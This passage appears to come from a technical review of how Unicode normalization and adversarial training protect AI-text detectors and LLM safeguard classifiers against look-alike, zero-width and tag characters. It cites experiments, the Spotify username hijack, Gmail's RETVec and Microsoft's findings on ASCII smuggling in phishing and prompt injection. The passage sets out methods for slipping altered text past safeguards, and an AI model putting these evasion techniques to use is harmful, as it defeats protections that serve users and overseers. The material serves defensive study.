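| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The detector fails badly only when the developer normalizes the training text but not the incoming text. It then catches almost no machine-written text that contains zero-width spaces. A company could do this by accident if one team routinely normalizes the training data and another builds the live service without that step.

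Normalizing at inference added 15.04 points for the model trained on normalized text but only 2.79 for the one trained on raw text. The two defenses largely substitute for each other, because the second model had already learned to handle most of the altered texts from its raw training data. It still missed about a quarter of the texts with zero-width spaces until the normalizer removed those spaces.

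### How cleaning the training data removes protection

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "Can you please book a flight to Paris?" twice, once in Latin letters and once with a Cyrillic а. Normalization makes the two copies identical, and deduplication, the usual next step, removes one of them. The model is never trained on the altered form, so it can't learn to treat both forms the same way.

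In a sample of 1,892 rows from the benchmark, only 1,223 were still distinct after normalization, a loss of 35.4%. The researchers name three alterations that the normalizer undoes completely: look-alikes, zero-width spaces and extra spaces. If all twelve forms were equally common, those three would account for only 25% of the rows. The normalizer probably undoes inserted paragraph breaks too, because after normalization the detector's score on texts with inserted breaks equals its score on unaltered texts to the hundredth of a point. Four forms out of twelve would account for 33% of the rows, which is closer to the observed loss.

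Keeping the duplicates would not restore the protection, because they would be exact copies of the clean rows. A safeguard team would lose the protection in the same way if it added altered copies to its training data and then normalized all of it. A team that wants a clean collection can normalize first and add the altered copies afterwards.

Deleting duplicates left the models trained on normalized text with about 35% fewer rows from the benchmark, or roughly 12% less training data overall. Some of the gap between the two kinds of training could also come from this difference in the amount of data.

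### Which differences are larger than chance

Each row of the table comes from a single training run per model, and chance affects the results a great deal. When the researchers trained one configuration with three random seeds, detection at a 1% false positive rate varied by 10.68 points. This measure is unstable because it depends on the few human texts with the highest scores, and 1% of the 200 distinct human documents in a subject area is only two documents.

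Which model did better also depended on the data. RoBERTa, another language model, scored nine points higher than BERT on the researchers' own validation data but nineteen points lower on the hidden test.

The evidence for normalizing at inference is stronger than the evidence against normalizing the training text. Each comparison between raw and normalized inference tests one trained model both ways, so variation between training runs can't explain the gains of 2.79 and 15.04 points. When both models get normalized text at inference, the model trained on raw text leads the one trained on normalized text by 2.05 points, but these are two separate training runs, so the difference could be chance.

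The researchers repeated all four combinations with an extra component that measures features such as sentence length and punctuation. The component lowered detection in every combination, but raw training with normalized inference again did best (94.72%) and normalized training with raw inference did worst (75.59%).

Regardless of those 2 points, raw training also helps if the normalizer fails or part of the system skips it. The raw-trained model then still catches 93.78% of the machine-written texts, while the other model catches 79.48%.

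### Two alterations out of twelve

Nearly all the benefit of normalizing at inference came from look-alikes and zero-width spaces. For the raw-trained model, detection fell by 0.09 to 0.24 points in nine of the other ten categories and rose from 88.9% to 89.6% on paraphrased text. Normalizing is worth these small losses only because detection in the first two categories rose by 11 and 23 points.

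Results for Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model and isn't trained on labelled examples, also changed most on the same two alterations. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a machine-written text above a human-written one, rose from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with look-alikes. In the other ten categories, its AUROC changed by at most 0.025.

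The way tokenizers split words explains the pattern. Look-alike characters broke words into so many fragments that the number of tokens grew 3.4 times for BERT and 4.1 times for DeBERTa. Synonyms don't fragment words, so a normalizer has nothing to repair.

The researchers also tested the four versions on two collections without such characters, HC3 Plus and MAGE. Average accuracy stayed between 93.14% and 93.55%, and switching the normalizer on or off made almost no difference. A deployer could therefore add a normalizer, see no change on ordinary English traffic and wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

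Adding far more altered examples helped little. The researchers trained the best configuration on the benchmark's complete training data, 9.38 million rows, or about six times as many as in the original training set. Detection on the hidden test rose by 0.55 points, which is well within what chance could produce, but detection on MAGE fell by 3.42 points, from 91.99% to 88.57%. The larger collection also gave the benchmark's own texts much more weight, so the alterations may not have caused the loss.

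Training against paraphrase did not help either. In an earlier version of the detector, the researchers added reworded copies to the training data and used a loss that pulled texts with the same label closer together in the model's internal representation. At a 5% false positive rate, detection on the hidden test fell from 97.65% to 95.88%. They think such training can make the model less sensitive to the small differences in style that reveal machine-written text.

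### What carries over to a safeguard

The main difference between the two tasks is that a detector of AI-written text classifies a text by its style, while a safeguard classifies it by what is being requested. The failure of paraphrase training may therefore not carry over to safeguards, because rewording a harmful request changes its style but leaves it harmful.

The findings about normalization are more likely to carry over to safeguards. A normalizer merges altered rows regardless of what their labels mean, and a tokenizer fragments a word containing a look-alike character in a request for help just as it does in an essay. The size of the effect could differ, though, because a safeguard may still recognize a harmful request from a few undamaged words, and because chat messages are often much shorter than the benchmark's documents.

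The English-only data also don't show how the normalizer harms text in other languages. It strips accents and deletes all joiners, so it would turn the Polish "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard) and damage ordinary Persian. A safeguard team should put its normalizer in the same place but use different rules.

Another gap is that *DeBERTa-ConPara* gives a detection rate for each alteration but no false positive rate for altered human text, which is the harmless text in this task. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, show how much a test can miss without that rate. They altered both human and machine-written texts and ran nine detectors on them, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human text.

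One of the detectors simply measures how probable a language model finds the text. Zero-width characters seemed to improve it greatly.

| Human texts | Machine-written texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.752 |
| Clean | Altered | 0.996 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.576 |

The detector was responding to the invisible characters, which in the middle row appeared only in machine-written text. It flagged 98% of the altered human documents in one collection and all 1,440 in a second.

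A safeguard test that alters only harmful messages could go wrong in the same way, and a classifier that flags all odd writing would get an excellent score on it. Oblakov and colleagues also altered harmless requests, which is how they found the extra false alarms in HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

Normalization removed most of this problem. Shill and Nandi deleted the zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. This cut the same detector's false positive rate on human text altered with zero-width characters from 98.5% to 1.0%, with no change to its threshold.

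The Unicode Consortium's full look-alike table replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but detection did not recover. The full table also raised false positives on clean human text for four of the nine detectors, while the short table raised them for none. A likely reason is that the full table also rewrites ordinary characters, for example changing "m" to "rn".

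### A normalizer in front of a Polish safeguard

*Baszta* tests a normalizer on an actual safeguard, a Polish classifier with 124 million parameters that scores text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its developers had trained it on altered copies of training examples and later added the normalizer at inference, a combination similar to the one that worked best for detecting AI-written text.

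The canonicalizer replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, joins letters separated by spaces, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It skips web addresses, email addresses and numbers. The developers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's verdicts changed. The classifier gives five verdicts per prompt, one for each category.

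| Alteration | In the training data | Verdicts changed, no canonicalizer | Verdicts changed, with canonicalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | Yes | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | Yes | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Missing diacritics | Yes | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Spaces inside words | No | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | No | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Several at once | Partly | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | | 8.7% | 3.0% |

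The average macro-F1 was 0.496 on the original prompts and 0.405 on the altered ones. The canonicalizer raised the score on the altered prompts to 0.473, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

Before the canonicalizer ran, the three alterations from the training data changed fewer verdicts than the two that were new to the model. Training may have helped, but this result doesn't prove it, because a word with many repeated letters may be harder to read than one with a look-alike character. To measure any benefit from training, the developers would need to run the same test on a copy of the model trained without alterations.

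The 0.0% for look-alikes is expected if the canonicalizer restored the original text. The developers caution that they tested only alterations they could generate, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the canonicalizer.

The canonicalizer deliberately leaves missing diacritics alone, since the model already copes with them fairly well.

The larger gap in this test is again the lack of harmless text. Of the 520 prompts, 505 carry the crime label and essentially none are safe, so the test would not reveal whether a canonicalizer made harmless Polish look suspicious. The developers had a similar problem when they chose thresholds, because those that gave the best F1 on these prompts made the classifier flag every safe text as crime. They refitted the thresholds on data that included safe texts, which lowered the false positive rate to 5.5%, and used these thresholds for the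 canonicalizer test.

### Alterations that the defense had not met

A defense that works on the alterations its developers anticipated may fail on others. Khan and P (2026) designed their experiment in *Antares-Smaug* around this risk. They studied Laya, an open model that takes a text, a question and a list of named answers, and returns a probability for each answer. A company might use it to sort support tickets without a person reading them.

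The attacks were divided into build families, which the defenses could use, and held-out families, which they could not. Some attacks change the characters of a text. Others add a sentence meant to steer the model towards a particular answer, which changes the content as well as the form.

The first defense was a sanitizer, a normalizer that also deletes sentences matching a list of suspicious phrases. Khan and P wrote it using only the build families. Before producing results for the held-out families, they recorded a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes with any edit. The second defense was extra training on 761 attacked examples. They compared the resulting model with a control trained on the same number of extra examples without attacks.

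The table shows how often attacks succeeded on items that the model answered correctly without the attack. An added sentence succeeds if the model gives the attacker's answer, and a character edit succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer.

| Attacks | Sanitizer, before and after | Training, control and trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentences, build | 22.9% → 6.5% | 20.0% → 0.4% |
| Added sentences, held out | 36.8% → 27.0% | 33.4% → 3.4% |
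| Character edits, held out | 34.9% → 23.7% | about 35% → 32% |

The sanitizer made the sentences it was written for 72% less successful, but new sentences only 27% less successful. A list of phrases misses new wording, while a trained model can recognize what such sentences have in common. Training on one family of sentences protected the model against the other families almost as well. Khan and P had predicted in writing that this training would help with little else, and they list that prediction among those that failed.

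The order is reversed for new character edits, where training barely helped. It lowered their success by only 3.7 points, even when all 761 extra examples contained character noise. Training on raw data helped the detector of AI-written text much more, raising detection of texts with look-alike characters from 11.0% to 85.8%, but that detector trained on the same alterations that the test used, and on far more of them. If the researchers sampled the benchmark evenly, it trained on about 33,000 machine-written examples of each alteration.

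A second sanitizer did much better on new character edits, cutting their success from 34.9% to 1.5%. Khan and P wrote it with the held-out families in mind and label it "informed", so this isn't a fair test of unseen attacks. The first sanitizer handles particular characters, such as the zero-width space, while the second applies NFKC and deletes every character that Unicode classes as a format or control character. But a developer could write such a rule without knowing which of those characters an attacker will choose.

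Neither sanitizer measurably lowered this model's accuracy on unattacked text. However, the 566 test items were mostly in English and tested broad judgments, such as whether a message was positive, so they would miss most damage to individual words.

Khan and P also combined the two defenses. They averaged attack success over all the character edits and over attacks that pad the text with irrelevant sentences.

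| Defense | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| First sanitizer | 17.4% |
| Informed sanitizer | 17.1% |
| Training on all build families | 16.0% |
| Training and informed sanitizer | 9.1% |

Combining the two defenses worked better than using either alone, as it did for the detector of AI-written text. But the combination here benefits from the informed sanitizer, and the trained and undefended models come from different training runs.

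Averages like these also understate what a persistent attacker can do. Khan and P calculated how often at least one of 34 held-out attacks would succeed on a given item, leaving out those that only change characters. With the first sanitizer, the rate was 84%, compared with 18% for the average single attack. With training, the rates were 58% and 5%, and with both training and the informed sanitizer, they were 35% and 3%.

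The experiment has limits. A language model wrote all the items and their labels, every model tested is a version of Laya, and each model with extra attack training comes from a single run. The same two people wrote both the attacks and the defenses. They kept the held-out families out of the first sanitizer's code, but knowing about those families could still have influenced how they wrote it.

### What each design can establish

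Only one of the three experiments involves a safeguard, and it is the one that reveals least about training. The table compares their designs.

| | *DeBERTa-ConPara* | *Baszta* | Khan and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges harm | No | Yes | No |
| Varies normalization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Varies training | Yes | Not in this test | Yes |
| Keeps some alterations from the defense | No | No | Yes |
| Reports false alarms on altered harmless text | No | No | No |
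| Languages | English | Polish | Mostly English |

The study of the AI-written text detector gives the best evidence on where to put a normalizer, because the researchers changed one step at a time and never saw the test labels. But they knew the benchmark's alterations when they built the normalizer, and the raw training data contained the same kinds. The detector's 97% detection rate on texts with look-alike characters therefore applies to familiar alterations. The first sanitizer in front of Laya gives better evidence about unfamiliar ones. It stopped only about a third of the new character edits that had worked without it.

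None of the three can show how many harmless messages a safeguard would wrongly flag after an alteration, with or without a normalizer. The large benchmark of normalizers doesn't show this either, since it compared them with each other and not with training.

A safeguard team could run the missing experiment itself by training one classifier on raw text plus altered copies of it and another on normalized text, then testing both with and without the normalizer. The test should alter both harmless and harmful messages, and include some alterations that neither the training data nor the normalizer's rules cover. Three random seeds would take only six training runs, because the team can switch the normalizer on and off without retraining.

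## Which version of the text each component should receive

The experiments so far changed the text that one classifier receives. In a deployed assistant, the same message usually goes to several components, and no single version of the text suits them all. A keyword filter checks whether parts of the message match a list, the classifier judges what the message asks for, the assistant answers it, and a stored record lets people check the decision later.

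| Recipient | Suitable version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | A heavily folded copy | The filter only compares strings, so nobody has to read the copy |
| Safeguard classifier | The assistant's text and a normalized copy | Judging only one of them leaves gaps |
| Assistant | The user's text in NFC | Stronger normalization can change what the user asked |
| Stored record | The text exactly as it arrived | Nobody can recover the original from a normalized copy |

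translit's maintainers give similar advice for the keyword filter. They tell developers to compare the folded copy with the policy but never to use it to rewrite a prompt. Their folding also leaves digits alone, because turning digits into letters would corrupt model names such as "gpt-4o", version numbers and quantities.

### Normalize before checking

Programmers have long made the mistake of checking text before putting it into standard form. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists this mistake as *CWE-180* and gives the example of a program that should only accept files in one folder. The program checks that the path begins with "/safe_dir/" and then computes the canonical path. The path "/safe_dir/../" passes the check, but the two dots mean the parent folder, so the canonical path is "/", the top of the file system. The corrected program computes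 the canonical path first and checks that.

The disarm documentation warns that NFKC can turn full-width angle brackets into the ordinary ones that web pages use for markup. A website that removes markup and then applies NFKC could therefore put markup back. *Is Unicode Safe?*, by jefftk, describes software in which one layer converts full-width characters after another layer has checked the text. The programmer who wrote the check might not know that the conversion exists.

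If a spelling corrector, a translation step that another team added, or anything else changes the message after the classifier checks it, the assistant receives text that the classifier never checked. The deployer can avoid this by listing every step that changes the text and putting the classifier after the last one.

### A username that changed twice

MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. Spotify had a related problem, which its engineers described in *Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking* (2013). The company kept two versions of each username: the verbatim name the user chose and a canonical name that its software used to find duplicates. "BigBird" and "bigbird" had the same canonical name, so a new user couldn't register one if the other was taken.

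The function that computed canonical names should have been idempotent, but it turned ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, written in small raised capitals, into "BIGBIRD" on the first pass and "bigbird" on the second. Different parts of the system ran it different numbers of times.

| Step | Passes | Account affected |
|---|---|---|
| Someone registers as ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ | 1 | BIGBIRD, a new account |
| That person asks for a password reset | 1 | BIGBIRD, so the email goes to its owner |
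| That person follows the link and sets a password | 2 | bigbird, which belongs to someone else |

Within hours, the engineers restricted registration to names that the function left unchanged. This was safe, but it excluded "BigBird", because the function changes its capitals. Their later fix ran the function again on its own output and rejected a name only if the two results differed, which allowed "BigBird" again.

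The function worked correctly under Python 2.4. It followed a standard that covered only the characters in Unicode 3.2, which did not include the raised capitals, and it stopped with an error when given one. Python 2.5 changed a module that the function relied on, which removed the error and broke the normalizer even though nobody had edited it.

A website can reject a username that changes when it is normalized a second time. A safeguard can run the same test on a message, but it can't reject the message for failing. Instead, the deployer can keep normalizing until the text stops changing, up to a fixed number of passes, and log the message as evidence of a bug. Idempotence, meaning that a second pass changes nothing, is one of seven properties that disarm's maintainers list and check by exhaustive enumeration and random tests. A test can try every code point, but not every combination of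 them.

### Normalizers inside tokenizers

A deployer who writes no normalization rules may still be running some in the tokenizer. Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, describes the stages of a tokenizer in *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025). The first stage is a normalizer, which can change the text before the tokenizer splits it. This stage is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Components*, and developers of safeguards have made different choices about it.

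| Model family | Safeguard that uses it | What the tokenizer does first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama Guard 3 | Nothing |
| DeBERTa-v2 | Prompt Guard 86M | Applies a precompiled character map |
| BERT, with default settings | Small custom classifiers | Removes control characters, accents and capitals |

Hugging Face states that its standard Llama tokenizer doesn't normalize text. paultendo reports the same for Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 tokenizer in *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*. The documentation for translit claims that modern tokenizers already apply NFC or NFKC, which is wrong for these models. A developer who relied on that claim might leave out a normalization step that the system needs.

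Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* identifies the safeguard as a DeBERTa-v2 model. The source file *tokenization deberta v2* lists the character map among that tokenizer's settings, but the setting's name doesn't show which characters the map changes. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that Meta's later changes to tokenization make the newer model more resistant to manipulated spaces and fragmented words.

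The BERT defaults are the easiest to overlook. In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, they turn "Héllo WORLD" into "hello world". A deployer could avoid any rule that strips accents, choose a classifier with these settings, and still merge "años" with "anos". The tokenizer also runs during training, so the classifier never learns from the separate forms that the tokenizer merges, and the deployer can't combine raw training with normalized inference for those forms.

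If the classifier and the assistant use different tokenizers, the errors that can result depend on which tokenizer normalizes more. If the classifier's tokenizer merges texts that the assistant's keeps distinct, the classifier may approve a harmful message because it looks identical to a harmless one. If the assistant's tokenizer merges more, the system repeats the mistake in MITRE's example, and the assistant could receive "Paris" in plain letters after the classifier judged the full-width version.

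Hugging Face's software can display a tokenizer's normalizer, which is enough when the normalizer is a named step such as NFC. If it is a precompiled map, the deployer can run pairs such as "Ｐａｒｉｓ" and "Paris" through both tokenizers and see which pairs produce the same tokens.

### Does the assistant need normalized text?

An assistant can often work out altered words from context, as in paultendo's test with two contracts and a set of hospital instructions. In one contract, paultendo altered words that can reverse a clause, such as the "not" in "shall not be limited to the total fees paid". GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each interpreted these words correctly in all 70 cases. They also interpreted every clause correctly when look-alike characters replaced 57% of the lowercase letters, and understood all 28 uses of "not" in the medical instructions.

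Contracts and medical instructions contain many clues to a missing word, so the result may not hold for short or unusual messages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, found only 10 of 23 clauses even in the clean contract, so we can learn little about look-alikes from its results. Newer large models probably do at least as well as the two that passed, but numbers may remain difficult. In "Take the 7 o'clock train", for example, the other words don't show which digit the writer meant. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models can tell when a character is a look-alike but don't understand some characters, such as a variant of the digit 7 that Gemini could not identify.

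Other software handles look-alike characters much less well. Exact searches miss the altered words, and paultendo argues that screen readers and programs that process medical records will also fail, but did not test them. Researchers have tested smaller language models. In a study by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov that paultendo cites, FinBERT, a model for financial text, failed to match 99.1% of altered headlines to the right company. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that a detector of AI-written text caught 100% of unaltered samples but only 59% after look-alikes replaced a fifth of the characters.

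The assistant can therefore usually interpret a message without rewritten text. But it undoes changes of form only after the classifier has checked the message, and engineers can't move that step earlier. Applying the same normalizer to both components doesn't close the gap, because if the normalizer misses a character, both receive it and the assistant may be the only one that recognizes the word. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, describe a general limit of this kind: no filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can separate every attack from every harmless prompt. They report that Fairoze and colleagues built on this result to create prompts that defeated four production systems and fourteen open safeguards.

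Rewriting the assistant's input can still save money by removing the extra tokens that look-alike characters create, as paultendo's normalizer did in the test. It might also help the assistant refuse harmful requests. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) explains that safety training can fail to carry over when a model receives the same text split into unusual tokens.

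But rewriting also removes information that the user may be asking about. During the contract review, GPT-5.2 mentioned the strange characters only when the prompt asked about signs of manipulation, and then it listed all of them. If the deployer had normalized the contract first, the model would have falsely reassured a user who suspected tampering. NFC is therefore a sensible limit for a general assistant, while a service that only reviews English contracts could normalize more and report the changes to the user.

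### Replace the text, judge two copies or add a signal

The simplest design normalizes the message and sends the result to both the classifier and the assistant. The assistant therefore doesn't receive superscripts or anything else that the normalization rule removes.

The deployer can normalize only the classifier's copy, so that the assistant still receives the original text. But then the classifier approves a text that the assistant never receives. For example, full case folding merges the German "in Maßen" (in moderation) and "in Massen" (in huge amounts), so the classifier may interpret a question about drinking huge amounts as one about moderate drinking and let the assistant answer it.

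A third design runs the classifier on both copies and flags the message if either score reaches the threshold. The normalized copy helps the classifier handle altered writing, and the assistant's copy preserves the distinctions that normalization removes. This also guarantees that the classifier has scored the exact text the assistant answers, as long as no later step changes it. The classifier needs a second run only when the two copies differ, so the extra computation is small if the normalizer changes few messages.

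The deployer can also give the classifier a measure of how much the normalizer changed the text. A simple one is the share of characters replaced or deleted, which is 2 out of 6 for "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters. Another is the number of tokens per byte, which paultendo recommends because it is predictable in ordinary English. It suits a multilingual service poorly because tokenizers also split ordinary text in less common languages into many pieces.

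Existing classifiers may make little use of such signs. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in 19 kinds of altered writing. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input, to recognize harmful content in ordinary writing, then applied it to the altered prompts. When the safeguards blocked a prompt, the probe almost always detected harmful content in it too, so there was little evidence that they reacted to odd formatting alone. But the probe was reliable for only a few of the alterations, and it can't show what caused a verdict.

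With invisible characters between the letters of 100 harmful prompts, one safeguard called 8 prompts safe even though the probe detected harmful content in them, and the other safeguard did so for 7. More training might correct those verdicts, since the information is already inside the model, but it can't help where the model never recovered the content.

A signal that a message is oddly written is weak evidence that it is harmful. Suppose the odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 1,000, and odd writing is five times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. The odds for an oddly written message are then 5 to 1,000, so about 199 of every 200 such messages are harmless. The signal can justify running the classifier again or trying to repair the text, but not blocking the message. A deployer who feeds the signal into the classifier also needs altered harmless examples in the training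 data.

### The arithmetic of judging two copies

Suppose each copy, judged separately, leads the classifier to flag 1% of harmless requests. The combined number of false alarms is

flagged in either copy = flagged in the first + flagged in the second − flagged in both.

Out of 10,000 harmless requests, each copy produces 100 flags, and the total depends on how many requests they share.

| Flagged in both copies | Flagged in either copy | Combined false positive rate |
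|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 80 | 120 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 199 | 1.99% |
| 0 | 200 | 2% |

The third row shows what independent errors would produce, since 1% of 1% of 10,000 is 1. Real errors are far from independent, because normalization leaves most messages unchanged, and those messages get the same verdict twice. Only messages that the normalizer changes can add false alarms. If it changes 30 of the 10,000, the combined false alarm rate can't exceed 1.3%.

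That limit protects English users more than others. A rule that strips accents changes nearly every Vietnamese message, so the rate for Vietnamese users could approach 2%.

The system misses a harmful request only when the classifier misses both the original and the normalized copy. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests in altered writing, the classifier misses 40 in their original form and 10 after normalization. The system then misses at most 10. It would miss 4 if the errors were independent (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04), and none if the classifier caught every request in at least one form. The number is probably closer to 10, because the classifier can miss an indirectly worded request in both forms.

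Judging a second copy of the text never increases the number of misses if the threshold stays the same. Lowering the threshold for a single copy doesn't either, so a fair comparison has to hold the false positive rate constant. A deployer who can accept a total false positive rate of 1% could set each threshold so that its copy flags at most 0.5% of harmless requests. This guarantees the limit but is stricter than necessary when the flags overlap. The deployer can instead measure the combined rate on a sample of harmless requests and lower both thresholds until it reaches 1%. Judging two copies is worthwhile if it then catches more harmful requests than judging one copy at the same 1% rate.

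### Versions, quotations and appeals

Spotify's engineers could not simply replace their faulty function, because several databases already contained the names it had produced. A deployer who maintains a keyword list can avoid this problem by storing the original keywords along with their folded forms.

Each stored verdict should also include the versions of the normalizer's tables, the tokenizer and the classifier. Otherwise, nobody can later tell why the system flagged a message on Monday and allowed it on Friday. Before an upgrade, the deployer can run the old and new normalizers on the same sample of messages and inspect every difference. The tables should come from a fixed version, so that an update to Python or the operating system can't change them unnoticed.

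Normalization also makes it harder to quote the user's text. Suppose a user writes "The ﬁle is in Ｐａｒｉｓ", with a ligature in "file" and full-width letters in "Paris". NFKC splits the ligature into two letters, so every later character moves one place to the right.

| Text | Length | Position of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 characters | 15 to 19 |
| After NFKC | 20 characters | 16 to 20 |

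If the classifier marks characters 16 to 20 of the normalized text as the reason for a flag, a program that copies those positions from the original will quote "ａｒｉｓ". To avoid this, the normalizer has to record which original character each new one came from. Hugging Face's "normalize" function does this, but its "normalize_str" function returns only the new text. When one original character becomes several, the program should quote the original character even if the classifier marked only some of the new ones.

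When a user appeals a decision, the reviewer needs to see the original message. If someone asked about taking 1½ tablets and the system kept only "11⁄2", the reviewer might uphold a flag that the normalizer had caused. The reviewer should see both versions side by side, with labels for invisible characters, which an ordinary display would hide. The page showing them must escape markup after normalization, because the normalized copy may contain angle brackets that the original did not.

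Keeping the original reduces users' privacy, particularly when messages are about health or crime. The deployer can let only reviewers read the text and delete it when the period for appeals ends, while keeping a record of the verdict and the software versions.

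## What deployed systems do

Operators of email and comment services dealt with altered text long before AI assistants became common. They publish less than researchers, and their figures usually describe a whole system, of which normalization or training is only one part.

### Gmail's word encoder

Google (2023) announced that Gmail's spam classifier had added RETVec, an encoder that turns words into vectors. Google wanted an encoder that could handle the look-alike and invisible characters spammers use to get past such classifiers.

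*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to encode words without a vocabulary. RETVec takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each code point as 24 binary digits, for a total of 384 digits per word. Replacing the a in "Paris" with a Cyrillic а changes only 4 of these digits. A small neural network then compresses the digits into 256 numbers, which the classifier receives in place of a token's vector.

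Google trained the small network on 88.8 million distinct words from web pages in 157 languages, plus some random strings. It used software to make 20 versions of each word, 16 of them with deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped characters. Training pulled the vectors of two versions of a word together and pushed those of different words apart. RETVec therefore uses learned invariance instead of a normalizer. It only places "doctro" close to "doctor", whereas a normalizer would make them identical.

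The binary digits seem to matter more than the training on typos, at least against deliberate attacks. Bursztein and colleagues ran three automatic attacks on small news classifiers. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time on average with SentencePiece, a common tokenizer, and 45.6% with the binary digits alone. Adding the network trained on typos lowered the rate only to 44.8%, though the network helped more with random typos.

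Google announced that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%. According to the paper, this figure is the reduction in missed spam. The engineers replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a version of Google's spam filter and kept everything else the same. At a false positive rate of 0.80%, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points, which implies that the share missed fell from about 1.34% (0.51/0.38) to about 0.83%.

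Google also reported 19.4% fewer false positives, and Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reports that missed spam fell by nearly 18%. Neither figure matches the paper's test, in which missed spam fell by 38% while the false positive rate stayed fixed. Google may have chosen a different threshold for the live system that lowered both error rates, but the announcement doesn't explain the difference.

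The paper's test is still unusually informative for a deployed system, because the engineers changed only the encoder. The result shows that the encoder helped, but not that it helped by tolerating odd spelling. RETVec also beat SentencePiece on unaltered text, averaging 88.0% accuracy against 85.8% across four public datasets, so some of the extra spam it caught may have been written normally. The evidence that RETVec saves computation is clearer, since Google reported that the classifier used 83% less time on its specialised chips.

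Google says RETVec needs no text preprocessing, but the software can convert text to lowercase first, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. The project's page, Google Research's *RETVec*, has carried a notice since April 2025 that nobody actively maintains the code, and the owner made the code read-only that October. Gmail may still use RETVec, since Google could maintain a private version.

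### A phishing campaign with invisible characters

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes an email campaign that Microsoft observed. The senders offered business loans and put invisible tag characters inside financial words. Recipients saw the ordinary words, but a filter searching for those exact words would miss them.

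Attackers also use tag characters to hide instructions to AI assistants. To find such instructions in emails, Microsoft's researchers wrote a signature, a search pattern that matched any email containing tag characters. The first version kept matching emails with the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. After the researchers excluded the flags, most remaining matches came from security products, mailbox providers and other researchers forwarding or testing such emails.

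On 8 February 2026, the signature matched about 21,000 emails. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the number peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. High volumes continued on weekdays until 15 May.

The invisible tag characters seem to have helped the senders little. Microsoft says other layers of its email protection flagged over 99% of the messages without needing to detect the characters. These layers include sender and link reputation checks, authentication checks, and trained spam classifiers. If the rate was the same every day, they missed fewer than about 24,000 messages on the peak day.

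This is good evidence for having several layers in email, but weak evidence about normalization or training. Microsoft doesn't report separate results for the layers that read the text and those that check the sender, so the spam classifiers could have caught most of the messages or hardly any. An assistant's safeguard also has fewer other signals to use, because a typed request has no sending domain or links to check, although the provider may know the account's history.

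One layer in Microsoft's product can take a picture of an email and extract the text with character recognition, which in effect normalizes the text by its appearance. Invisible characters don't show up in the picture, so the software doesn't need a list of them. Look-alike characters are harder for this method, as Lee and colleagues found with emails about Bitcoin fraud.

Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match", which means removing tag characters and other invisible characters from an email's subject and body before comparing them with keywords or signatures. Removing all such characters is safe here, as it is for any keyword list.

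Microsoft also recommends treating tag characters as a strong sign of abuse, since ordinary email rarely contains them. The strength of that sign depends on what attackers are doing. Before the campaign, most matches were harmless. Over the period Microsoft measured, about 96% of matches came from the campaign's finance-themed senders. After 15 May, the senders continued the campaign but largely stopped using tag characters, so a filter that relied on them would have missed most of the later emails.

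Most of the emails passed through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing platform. Microsoft shared its findings with the company, which then tested its own moderation system. ActiveCampaign reported that messages with invisible characters get the same verdicts as the plain versions, and that the system treats heavy use of these characters as suspicious. This is a direct claim of invariance, but the company gave no figures, and the test doesn't show how the system behaved in February. Even an invariant classifier will pass a loan offer with invisible characters if it passes the same offer in plain text, unless the characters themselves raise suspicion.

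### The Perspective API

Perspective API scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, runs it for publishers and websites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Jigsaw introduced in December 2021 for ten additional languages.

The model takes the bytes of a comment as input and has no fixed vocabulary. At each position, it scores blocks of one to four bytes and combines their vectors with weights based on the scores. It then halves the length of the sequence to save computation. The model learns the scoring during training, so it can group bytes differently to suit the data.

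Jigsaw first trained the model on web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then on 38 million labelled examples, heavily skewed towards English. The table compares it with two models that use word pieces. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. The test comments come from the service's real traffic and are partly translated.

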